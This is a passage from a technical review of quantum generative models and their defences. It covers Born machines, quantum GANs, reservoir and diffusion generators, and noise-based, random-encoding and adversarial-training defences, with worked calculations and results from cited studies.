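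The loss explains only part of the failure. When Raj and colleagues trained a 16-qubit IQP circuit on exact likelihood, the share of unseen valid strings it produced rose from 0.17 to 0.20, while the best classical models reached about 0.5. Making the circuit larger did not help. The fermionic machine succeeded because its developers built the rule into the circuit by using gates that cannot change the number of ones. On genetic data, where correlations between pairs of positions matter most, the IQP machine came closer to the best classical model, with 0.112 against 0.141.

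### Encoding, finite runs and hardware noise

A developer also has to choose how to encode classical data in qubits. Angle encoding uses each number to rotate one qubit, so a 784-pixel image needs 784 qubits. Amplitude encoding fits the same image into 10 qubits, but it discards the overall brightness because the squared amplitudes must add to 1. Reading the image back takes many runs, since each measurement returns only one 10-bit string.

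Hardware errors widen the distribution. If a circuit spreads its errors well enough, Ngo and colleagues model the noisy output as

(1 − γ)q + γu, with γ ≈ 1 − exp(−2sr)

where q is the ideal distribution, u is the uniform distribution over all strings, s is the number of two-qubit gates, and r is the error rate for each qubit after each gate. With 100 gates and an error rate of 0.1%, γ is about 0.18. A perfect generator for the 30-bit task would then produce invalid strings 15.5% of the time. It would still cover every valid string, so this noise mainly reduces precision.

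Error mitigation can remove the noise from averages, but it requires exponentially more runs. For the MMD, Ngo and colleagues estimate that full mitigation multiplies the number of runs by up to exp(16sr), which is a factor of 5 in the example above and about 3,000 if the error rate rises to 0.5%. In their simulations with 12 qubits, removing all the noise gave the worst models when the number of runs was smallest, while leaving it all in was worst with more runs on two of the three datasets. Mitigation gives measured strings positive and negative weights, so it corrects averages during training but does not supply clean samples afterwards.

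### Quantum GANs that learn the average image

*On the Generalization Limits of Quantum Generative Adversarial Networks* (Frkatovic, Malemath and colleagues, 2025) tested QuGAN and IQGAN, the two fully quantum GANs with the most promising published images. Both use principal component analysis (PCA), a classical statistical method, to compress each picture to a few numbers, and reverse the compression after generating.

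Trained on handwritten 3s, IQGAN produced an image almost identical to the average 3. The researchers then replaced its circuit with a random number generator, and the images looked similar, because the PCA step supplied most of the shape. They also measured the trained generators repeatedly, turned the resulting strings into images, and computed FIDs. The FIDs were about the same as those for uniformly random strings, and on CIFAR-10 random strings sometimes scored better than IQGAN.

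Their theory explains why the average is such a strong attractor. State fidelity F measures how similar two quantum states are, from 0 to 1. If the generator always outputs the same pure state |γ⟩ and the data have density matrix ρ, then

F = √⟨γ|ρ|γ⟩ ≤ √λ_max(ρ)

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of ρ. For 100 equally common and perfectly distinguishable images, the best possible state fidelity is 0.1. The state that reaches the limit is the leading eigenvector of ρ, which for each class of digits looks much like the class average.

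The bound does not limit what a generator can produce when measured. For a distribution of 98% dogs and 2% foxes, ρ = 0.98|00⟩⟨00| + 0.02|11⟩⟨11|. The dogs-only pure state has a state fidelity of 0.990 with ρ. The Born machine from the earlier example has only 0.980, although measuring it gives dogs and foxes in exactly the right proportions. Training it for state fidelity would therefore remove the foxes. The poor FIDs need a different explanation, and Frkatovic and colleagues point to the heavy compression and the limited range of functions that the circuits can express.

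Discarding ancilla qubits makes the output state mixed, which lifts the bound. Adding six ancillas to a six-qubit generator improved its copy of a target image and gave its outputs some variety. But such circuits failed again when Frkatovic and colleagues trained them on several classes of digits.

### A generator whose circuit nobody trains

A developer can avoid barren plateaus by leaving the circuit fixed. *Generative quantum extreme learning machines* (Płodzień, 2026) uses a random number to set the angles of 12 qubits. As this number changes, each qubit rotates twice as fast as the one before. A fixed circuit, called the reservoir, then acts on the qubits. Measuring them gives 298 features, each the product of up to three outcomes counted as +1 or −1. Only the linear map from these features to a data point is trainable.

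To test how much the reservoir contributes, Płodzień also ran the model with no gates. On a one-dimensional target with five peaks, using features averaged over many runs, the gate-free version scored better, with a squared MMD of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ against 8.5 and 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ for two entangling reservoirs. Other targets gave mixed results. On a two-dimensional target with four lobes, an entangling reservoir did best, with 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ against 10 × 10⁻⁴ without gates, while another scored 66 × 10⁻⁴. Restarting the training could change the results as much as changing the reservoir did, so these rankings are only rough.

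The mathematical results are firmer. For reservoirs made of Clifford gates, which can create entanglement, each averaged feature is a single product of sines and cosines of the encoded angles. The reservoir determines which of these products the linear map receives but adds no new functions, and an ordinary computer can calculate all the products. Other gates mix the products, but the encoding still determines which functions are available.

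Increasing the random reservoir's depth from 1 to 16 made the averaged version worse, raising its squared MMD on the five peaks more than tenfold. At depth 16, the features also hardly varied with the random input, so a real device would need about 2ⁿ runs to measure them. Hirviniemi and colleagues describe the same danger for other circuits that feed averages to a neural network. If the averages barely depend on the input, the generator produces nearly the same output every time, a form of mode collapse that can happen even when the circuit is untrained.

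### Quantum diffusion for malware records

*Fully Quantum Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Malware Records* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of a quantum generator's usefulness. Security researchers would like to share synthetic records because real malware is dangerous and can reveal who was attacked. An autoencoder compressed each of 19,834 programs from 17 malware families to 32 numbers. The main version of the model stored these numbers in the amplitudes of five qubits, and a circuit with one ancilla and 11,520 trainable angles denoised them in ten steps. The team simulated the circuit on ordinary computers.

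They trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. The table gives the macro-F1 scores for two amplitude encodings. Macro-F1 is an average over families, and a perfect score is 1. The sign-split encoding uses a sixth qubit to keep positive and negative values separate.

| Source of the training records | Basic encoding | Sign-split encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Random quantum states | 0.076 | 0.039 |
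| Quantum diffusion | 0.114 | 0.036 |
| Classical network of the same size | 0.218 | 0.367 |
| Perfect generator with this encoding | 0.605 | 0.593 |

The classical network kept the encoding, the ten steps and the decoder and replaced only the circuit, so the circuit explains the gap between it and the quantum model. A classical diffusion model with 11,404 parameters that worked directly on the 32 numbers reached 0.442. Classifiers trained on real records alone scored 0.635, and adding the quantum model's records to the training data lowered the score to 0.593.

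The circuit learned its training objective, reducing the denoising error by 63% with the basic encoding, but it mostly moved every record towards the region that all families share. Average state fidelity in that encoding was 0.944 between records from different families, slightly above the 0.938 for records from the same family, so the loss did little to keep families apart. The sign-split encoding separated the families, which helped the classical network, but the circuit then learned much less.

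The model did well on two privacy tests. None of its generated records was closer to a training record than 90% of real test records were, and a membership attack based on the model's loss did no better than guessing. But random states also passed the distance test, so Tran and colleagues warn against reading the privacy results without the utility results.

They also found a leak outside the circuit. A quantum state always has length 1, so the decoder restored each record's length by reusing lengths from the training data. An attacker could use these to rank a member above a non-member 80% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Smoothing the lengths reduced this to about 51% with no measurable loss of utility. Drawing them from a differentially private histogram worked equally well, with little loss of utility at a privacy budget of 1 or more, but the privacy guarantee covers only the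 lengths.

Running the trained model on a quantum computer would take a very large number of attempts, because a run counts only if the ancilla reads 0 at all ten steps, which happens about three times in ten million. A training penalty raised the acceptance rate to 14%, but the macro-F1 score fell to 0.077, about the same as for random states.

Tran and colleagues also simulated depolarising noise after every layer of gates, here with the basic encoding:

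| Error rate per qubit and layer | Trained on synthetic records | Trained on real and synthetic records | Squared MMD from real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.110 | 0.592 | 1.78 |
| 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.624 | 3.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.625 | 5.42 |

Even the lower error rate reduced the score to below that of noiseless random states. But the noisier records did less harm when mixed with real ones, probably because they looked so unlike real records that classifiers could treat them separately. Anyone who reported only the middle column of scores would conclude that noise had improved the model.

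### The baseline for a defended quantum model

Experimenters need to compare a defended circuit with its undefended version, using the same encoding, hardware noise and number of runs, and also with random outputs and a perfect generator that has the same encoding. If a defence lowered the malware model's score from 0.114 to 0.095, the drop of 0.019 would look small, but it would be half of the circuit's advantage over random states. The undefended malware circuit's score is only 7% of the way from the random score to the perfect one.

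The comparison should also include a classical model of similar size with a comparable defence and, for models with a fixed circuit, a version with no gates. Without these controls, the experimenter could credit the quantum circuit with fidelity that comes from the encoding or from ordinary software around the circuit, such as the PCA step in IQGAN. Robustness needs the same controls, because a generator that always draws the average digit ignores its random input and is therefore perfectly robust to changes in it.

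## Defending quantum models with noise, random encodings and adversarial training

Researchers have tested defences for quantum models mostly on classifiers, so estimates of how much a defence degrades a quantum generator's output come largely from calculation. The calculation is simplest for depolarising noise.

### What depolarising noise gains and costs

With probability p, depolarising noise replaces the state ρ of n qubits with the completely random state I/2ⁿ, which gives every string the same probability:

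ρ → (1 − p)ρ + p · I/2ⁿ

When two states ρ and σ pass through this noise, the random parts cancel in their difference, which becomes (1 − p)(ρ − σ). Their trace distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any measurement outcome, is therefore also multiplied by 1 − p. An attacker who replaces ρ with σ changes the output distribution by only 1 − p times as much as without the noise.

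The noise also changes the output when there is no attack. If the generator has learned the data distribution P perfectly, measuring it with the noise applied gives samples from (1 − p)P + pU, where U is the uniform distribution over all strings. This distribution's total variation distance from P is p · TV(P, U).

Suppose P gives two of the eight three-bit strings a probability of ½ each. U puts six eighths of its probability on strings that P never produces, so TV(P, U) is 0.75 and the loss at p = 0.1 is 0.075. Gates leave the completely random state unchanged, so ten layers with p = 0.1 act like one layer with p = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, and the loss is 0.49.

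The table shows how well this works against an attacker who makes the circuit produce the first string every time. In the last two rows, the developer knows which strings are valid and discards any that are not.

| Defence | Distance from the data, no attack | Distance from the data, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| One noisy layer | 0.075 | 0.49 |
| Ten noisy layers | 0.49 | 0.49 |
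| One noisy layer, invalid strings discarded | 0 | 0.49 |
| Ten noisy layers, invalid strings discarded | 0 | 0.34 |

Ten layers reduce the attacker's effect on the output from 0.50 to 0.17, but only by making the model as bad without an attack as with one. Discarding invalid strings works better because the remaining noise is random valid strings, which is what P consists of in this example. It would work less well on uneven data. If the two strings stood for dogs (98% of the data) and foxes (2%), ten noisy layers and the same filter would raise the share of foxes to 17%.

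A developer could get the same trade-off on an ordinary computer by replacing a fraction p of the samples with random strings. Noise in real devices can give a worse trade-off, because it usually acts on each qubit separately. If the valid strings are 000 and 111 and noise randomises each qubit with probability 0.1, the loss is 0.14 instead of 0.075. The trace distance between the states |000⟩ and |111⟩ falls only from 1 to 0.986, because a majority vote over the three noisy bits nearly always identifies the original.

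### A quantum GAN that tolerated noise

One experiment seems to contradict this calculation. *Noise robustness and experimental demonstration of a quantum generative adversarial network* (Anand, Romero and colleagues, 2020) reports that simulated noise during training did not affect a quantum GAN's performance.

Their generator was a two-qubit circuit with three adjustable angles. It took a random number between −1 and 1 as input and returned the average measurement of the first qubit over 1,000 runs, also between −1 and 1. The discriminator was an ordinary neural network. The target data came from the same circuit with fixed angles, so a perfect fit was possible. Training started from angles close to those.

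The experiments used amplitude damping, which makes a qubit decay from 1 to 0, and dephasing, which destroys superpositions, rather than depolarising noise. With damping at a probability of 0.09, training recovered the target's shape, though with visible tails. With dephasing at the same level, training did not converge, and the output had a third peak that the target lacked. Combining several kinds of noise at this level gave very bad results. The combined noise made no clear difference only at levels typical of the hardware, 0.0033 for damping and 0.0022 for dephasing. The group also trained the generator on a two-qubit Rigetti processor in about 30 two-hour sessions, and the result was close to the target. The description "unaffected" therefore applies only to mild noise in a very small circuit, and the experiments did not include an attacker.

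The form of the output probably also helped. Depolarising noise multiplies an average by 1 − p, which shrinks the output distribution towards zero but adds no random strings. A developer can undo this in two ways. One is to train with the noise present, which can find angles whose noiseless output is 1/(1 − p) times as large, as long as that output still fits between −1 and 1. The other is to divide each average by 1 − p on an ordinary computer. Dividing also magnifies the sampling error, so the same precision takes 1/(1 − p)² times as many runs, or about eight times as many after the ten layers above.

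Anand and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that noise does not change which angles are best. They did not train a generator without noise and then run it on a noisy circuit, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Training in noise helps a Born machine much less, because its output is the measured strings themselves and noise gives every string a probability of at least p/2ⁿ. Training can compensate for this if every string is at least that common in the data. In the three-qubit example, training cannot make the six invalid strings any rarer, so the loss stays at 0.075.

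Undoing the noise also removes the protection. If a noisy generator gives the same output as a noiseless one for every input, its output also changes just as much when an attacker alters the input.

### Secret random encodings

Gong, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings*, object that white noise erases information that a classifier needs. Their defence hides the state instead. A sender, Alice, picks a random circuit E from a codebook she secretly shares with the receiver, Bob. She applies E to the data state, and Bob applies the reverse circuit E† before classifying it. An attacker, Eve, can apply her own circuit between these two steps but does not know E. Without an attack, E and E† cancel, so on an ideal device the defence does not reduce accuracy.

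Eve starts with a circuit that does nothing and tries to follow the gradient of Bob's loss. Gong and colleagues prove that this gradient averages zero over the codebook and that its variance shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, n, so Eve faces a barren plateau. The proof requires the codebook to be a unitary 2-design, meaning that its first- and second-order averages match those of the full set of quantum circuits. A circuit with about n² gates is enough. Encoding small blocks of qubits separately takes only about n gates but gives a looser limit on Eve's gradient. In the group's simulations of classifiers with 4 to 14 qubits, the variance fell exponentially, as predicted.

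These gradients are small, but Eve may still be able to measure them. If she uses ordinary rotation gates and Bob measures one qubit, the theorem limits the variance to about 2^(1−n). Measuring a gradient of the corresponding size takes about 2^(n−1) runs, which is 550 billion for 40 qubits but only 8,192 for 14. If Alice keeps using the same E and Eve can see Bob's loss, the defence hides the gradient without removing the harmful changes, which Eve could find at 14 qubits.

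A new secret encoder for every state gives real protection. Averaged over the codebook, any attack circuit U that Eve chooses without knowing E turns into depolarising noise with

p = (4ⁿ − |Tr U|²) / (4ⁿ − 1)

where Tr U is the sum of the diagonal entries of U. If Eve rotates one qubit by an angle of 0.1 (in the convention exp(−0.1iX)), she could normally shift the output probabilities by up to 0.1 in a direction of her choice. With the encoding, the same rotation becomes noise with p ≈ 0.01. Averaging over random draws, the usual way to attack a randomised defence, does not help her, because the average contains no direction to follow.

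Eve can still ruin the output by flipping a single qubit, because decoding spreads the damage and leaves Bob with a practically random state. She can also cancel the encoding if she learns E. The encoding doesn't protect against an attacker who alters an image before Alice encodes it, because E† undoes E and Bob receives the altered image intact.

Gong and colleagues also propose secret quantum error correction, which stores each logical qubit in several physical ones and repairs isolated errors. With five physical qubits per logical qubit, an attacker who alters 1% of the physical qubits without knowing how they are grouped would damage roughly 0.1% of the logical ones, because damaging a logical qubit requires altering at least two of its five physical qubits. The grouping must stay secret, because an attacker who knows it can treat the code and the classifier as one larger, more vulnerable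 classifier. Error correction also removes ordinary hardware noise, so it could improve both fidelity and robustness in a generator, but it requires several times as many qubits.

### Training a generator through a random encoding

Bob's classifier keeps its gradients because he knows E and can undo it. A generator would keep its gradients too if its developer knew E. The generator in a quantum GAN learns by following the gradient of the discriminator's output, so if the real data were encoded and it had to imitate them without access to E, it would probably face the same barren plateau as Eve.

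The encoder and decoder also introduce errors on real hardware. Suppose they add 100 two-qubit gates in total, each with a 0.1% chance of an error on each of its two qubits. With these 200 chances of an error, about 18% of the samples would become random strings, according to the noise estimate used earlier for Born machines.

Many generators would gain nothing from this defence. A Born machine that measures its qubits locally outputs only classical strings, so Eve has no quantum state to intercept. The defence is useful when a generator sends quantum states to someone else. Gong and colleagues leave unsupervised learning, which includes generative models, to future work.

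### Why noise costs a classifier less

A two-class quantum classifier usually averages the results of many runs and takes the sign of the average. Depolarising noise multiplies the average by 1 − p, which never changes its sign. With enough runs, the noisy classifier therefore gives the same answer as the noiseless one to every input, attacked or not, so the noise doesn't reduce accuracy or improve robustness. It only increases the number of runs needed.

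Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, considers a classifier that answers after a single measurement. Depolarising noise turns its accuracy A into (1 − p)A + p/2. A more accurate classifier is then also more accurate in noise, so Liu concludes that there is no trade-off. Noise can still do harm, however, since at p = 0.1 it lowers an accuracy of 90% to 86%. A similar rule holds for a generator with output distribution Q:

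TV(P, (1 − p)Q + pU) ≤ (1 − p) · TV(P, Q) + p · TV(P, U)

Improving Q lowers the first term on the right, but the second is a cost that no improvement to Q reduces.

For other perturbations, Liu finds that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Let A* be the probability that a perturbation leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. If there are two equally common classes and changes of answer are independent of errors, the accuracy under perturbation is

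Ã = A · A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*)

When A* is below ½, raising A lowers Ã. At A* = 0.4, a classifier with 60% accuracy scores 48% under perturbation, and one with 90% accuracy scores 42%. This happens because changing a wrong answer can make it correct. The formula does not apply directly to generators, whose samples have no single correct answer.

White noise can also provide a guarantee like that of differential privacy, because it gives every outcome some minimum probability. But this guarantee is weaker for generators. At p = 0.1, the privacy budget is ln 19 ≈ 2.9 for a single measurement of one qubit, but about 9.1 for a generator that measures ten qubits, because the same noise is spread over 1,024 possible strings.

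### Amplitude and angle encoding under attack

In *SoK*, Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest tests of quantum classifiers, simulating nine-qubit circuits on handwritten digits (MNIST) and Android malware from 23 classes. They first compressed each example to nine numbers for angle encoding or 512 for amplitude encoding. The table gives accuracy for the most accurate amplitude model, a shallow angle model and a classical network. The noise is depolarising, with probability 0.01 at each gate, and the attacks follow the gradient for several steps.

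| Dataset and model | No noise or attack | Noise only | Attack, ε = 0.01 | Attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, amplitude, 50 layers | 92.6% | 9.7% | 22% | 0% |
| Digits, angle, 2 layers | 66.0% | 59.2% | 32% | 3% |
| Digits, classical | 96.6% | – | 95% | 9% |
| Malware, amplitude, 50 layers | 67.0% | 4.8% | 15% | 0% |
| Malware, angle, 2 layers | 49.8% | 47.0% | 19% | 15% |
| Malware, classical | 95.9% | – | 93% | 10% |

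Noise reduced both amplitude models to about the level of guessing, which is 10% for digits and 4.3% for malware. Nowmi and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness conflict, since the deep amplitude circuits were the most accurate and collapsed most completely. They did not test gradient attacks and noise together, because the simulations would have taken too long. They also left out random encodings because these made the circuits too deep to simulate.

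Some of the apparent weakness of amplitude encoding may come from a larger total attack budget. If the attack changes the compressed numbers, as seems likely, a budget of 0.1 per number allows a total change of length 2.3 across 512 numbers but only 0.3 across nine. The models were also trained without noise and exposed to it only in testing, whereas Anand and colleagues trained their generator with the noise present.

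The noise results are the most relevant to generators. Noise accumulates with circuit depth, so deepening a generator's circuit to fit its data could make the samples it actually produces worse. The attack results apply only to generators that encode an input, such as a class label or a random latent vector. A Born machine that always starts from the same state has no such input to attack.

### Guarantees for classifiers and their counterparts for generators

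*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers* (Dowling, West and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Quantum Information* in January 2026) proves limits on three kinds of attack. The first is a weak change to every part of the input. To change the predicted class, the attacker must move the encoded state by more than |y| in the 1-norm (twice the trace distance), where y is the classifier's average output. The proof uses the fact that no quantum process can increase the distance between two states, so it also holds for noisy circuits.

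How far an attack moves the state depends on the encoding. Changing each of N numbers by ε moves an angle-encoded state by roughly √N · ε, so for a 784-pixel image and |y| = 0.5 the guarantee holds only up to about ε = 0.018. An amplitude-encoded state moves by roughly ε, regardless of N. This does not necessarily contradict the collapse that Nowmi and colleagues observed, because the estimate assumes that ε is small compared with typical input values, and the guarantee is weak if the trained classifier's |y| is small.

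A generator gets a similar guarantee without a margin, because its output distributions for two inputs differ by at most the trace distance between the encoded states. With angle encoding and nine inputs, changing each input by 0.1 shifts the output distribution by at most 0.29 in total variation. With 784 inputs the limit is practically 1, the largest value total variation can take, so the guarantee is useless.

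Like a Lipschitz limit, this prevents the output from changing sharply with the input. But the lower bounds for smooth classical generators do not apply, because measuring the state can pick a cluster at random, as in the two-qubit example of dogs and foxes. The bounds also do not apply to a mixture of smooth classical generators, because it can pick a cluster at random too.

Dowling and colleagues also consider attacks that make large changes to only a few input numbers. With amplitude encoding, such an attack usually moves the state only slightly. With angle encoding, it fails unless the circuit scrambles information, spreading a change in one qubit across many others. Without scrambling, a classifier that measures only a few qubits is protected because the change may never reach them. But a generator measures all its qubits, so a change to one qubit can always affect at least one output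 bit. Keeping changes local also reduces fidelity, because a circuit that starts from independent qubits can correlate two distant bits only if something influences both.

The third kind of attack uses a single change to fool the classifier on every input. Dowling and colleagues find that angle-encoded classifiers resist it if their circuits are chaotic enough, though this result rests partly on a conjecture that they support with simulations. Chaotic circuits are a doubtful choice for a generator, since highly random ones tend to have barren plateaus.

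### Adversarial training

Developers can also train quantum classifiers adversarially. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (Georgiou, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies how well the resulting robustness extends to new data. Its upper bound on the gap between training and test loss includes an extra term for the attack. This term shrinks as 1/√m for m training examples, so four times as much data halves it.

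The extra term again depends strongly on the encoding. When the attacker changes the classical input, the term vanishes for angle encoding as the number of inputs grows, but for amplitude encoding it grows at least in proportion to that number. These are upper limits, so they do not prove that amplitude encoding needs more data in practice. They also concern only the gap between training and test loss, and a model with a small gap can still lose much of its accuracy on clean inputs.

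The harm to a generator can be much larger. Suppose a developer trains a three-qubit Born machine on 000 and 111 by maximum likelihood, and an attacker may flip one bit of each training string. Every three-bit string is at most one flip from 000 or 111, so the robust model has to give some probability to all eight. The worst-case likelihood is highest when each string has probability 1/8, so the model learns nothing from the data. With ten bits, the robust model spreads its probability evenly over 22 strings, and only 1 sample in 11 is valid.

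This is the same widening that adversarial training causes in flows, and it would affect any model of strings, classical or quantum. Born machines are usually trained with the maximum mean discrepancy, which penalizes a missing string far less than the likelihood does, so in practice the widening would probably be smaller.

### Poisoned data and altered circuits

Noise is also an unreliable defence against poisoned training data. In an attack called QUID, the attacker relabels training examples as the class whose encoded states lie farthest away. When Nowmi and colleagues relabelled half of a smaller set of digits, the accuracy of a 50-layer amplitude model fell from 84.3% to about 15% without noise, and from 15.5% to about 10% with noise. They take this as a sign that noise weakens the attack, because the model kept 63% of its original accuracy with noise and 18% without. But noise had removed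 most of the model's accuracy even without poisoning.

Another experiment tested a backdoor attack that adds a hidden trigger pattern to half the training images of one digit and leaves their labels correct. When a test image contained the trigger, a two-layer amplitude model classified it as the attacker's chosen digit 99% of the time without noise and 100% of the time with noise. For a 50-layer model, the rate fell from 99% without noise to 7% with noise, but only because the noise had made the whole model useless.

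Depolarising noise would also affect poisoned and genuine data alike in a generator. At p = 0.1, it would reduce both a planted mode and an equally rare genuine mode from 5% of the samples to about 4.5%.

An attacker can also alter the circuit itself. *Backdoor Threats in Variational Quantum Circuits* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) tabulates ten studies, all on classifiers and optimisation circuits, but two of the methods could also threaten generators. One hides the change in the compiler, which translates a circuit into instructions for a particular device, so inspecting the original circuit does not reveal it. A developer would have to check samples from the compiled generator and could easily overlook a small planted mode. The other corrupts zero-noise extrapolation, which estimates a noiseless average from runs at several noise levels. Each run looks normal but the extrapolated result is wrong,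 which could distort the training of a generator that uses such averages.

### An experiment to measure the trade-off

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Quantum Machine Learning for 6G Network Intelligence and Adversarial Threats*, call for research on the trade-off between robustness and generative performance. In their experiment, attacking a quantum model that allocates network resources cut network throughput by up to 46%. They list gradient masking as a possible defence, although it can leave a model as fragile as before. None of the studies in this section measures the fidelity of a defended quantum generator under attack.

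A useful first experiment could simulate 12 qubits on an ordinary computer. There are only 4,096 possible strings, so the simulation can calculate every output probability and the exact total variation distance from the data. The data should include many invalid strings and a known rare mode, perhaps 2% of the total. The generator should take a latent input that the attacker can change. Later experiments could cover the circuit, the measurement and the hardware, which Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues (2026) list as further targets in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*.

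The experimenters would train the generator with each defence at several strengths and attack it with full knowledge of the defence, except for any secret key. At each strength they would record the generator's distance from the data with and without an attack, the share of invalid strings and the share of samples in the rare mode. They would then run the same circuits on hardware to measure how much the extra gates reduce fidelity. With 10,000 samples, the standard error on a 2% share is only 0.14 percentage points, so they could detect even a modest loss of the rare mode.

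The comparison needs to include an undefended circuit, a classical model of similar size, and the simplest possible defence, which replaces a fraction p of the samples with random strings. A quantum defence justifies its extra gates only if it gives the same protection as this random replacement with less loss of fidelity.
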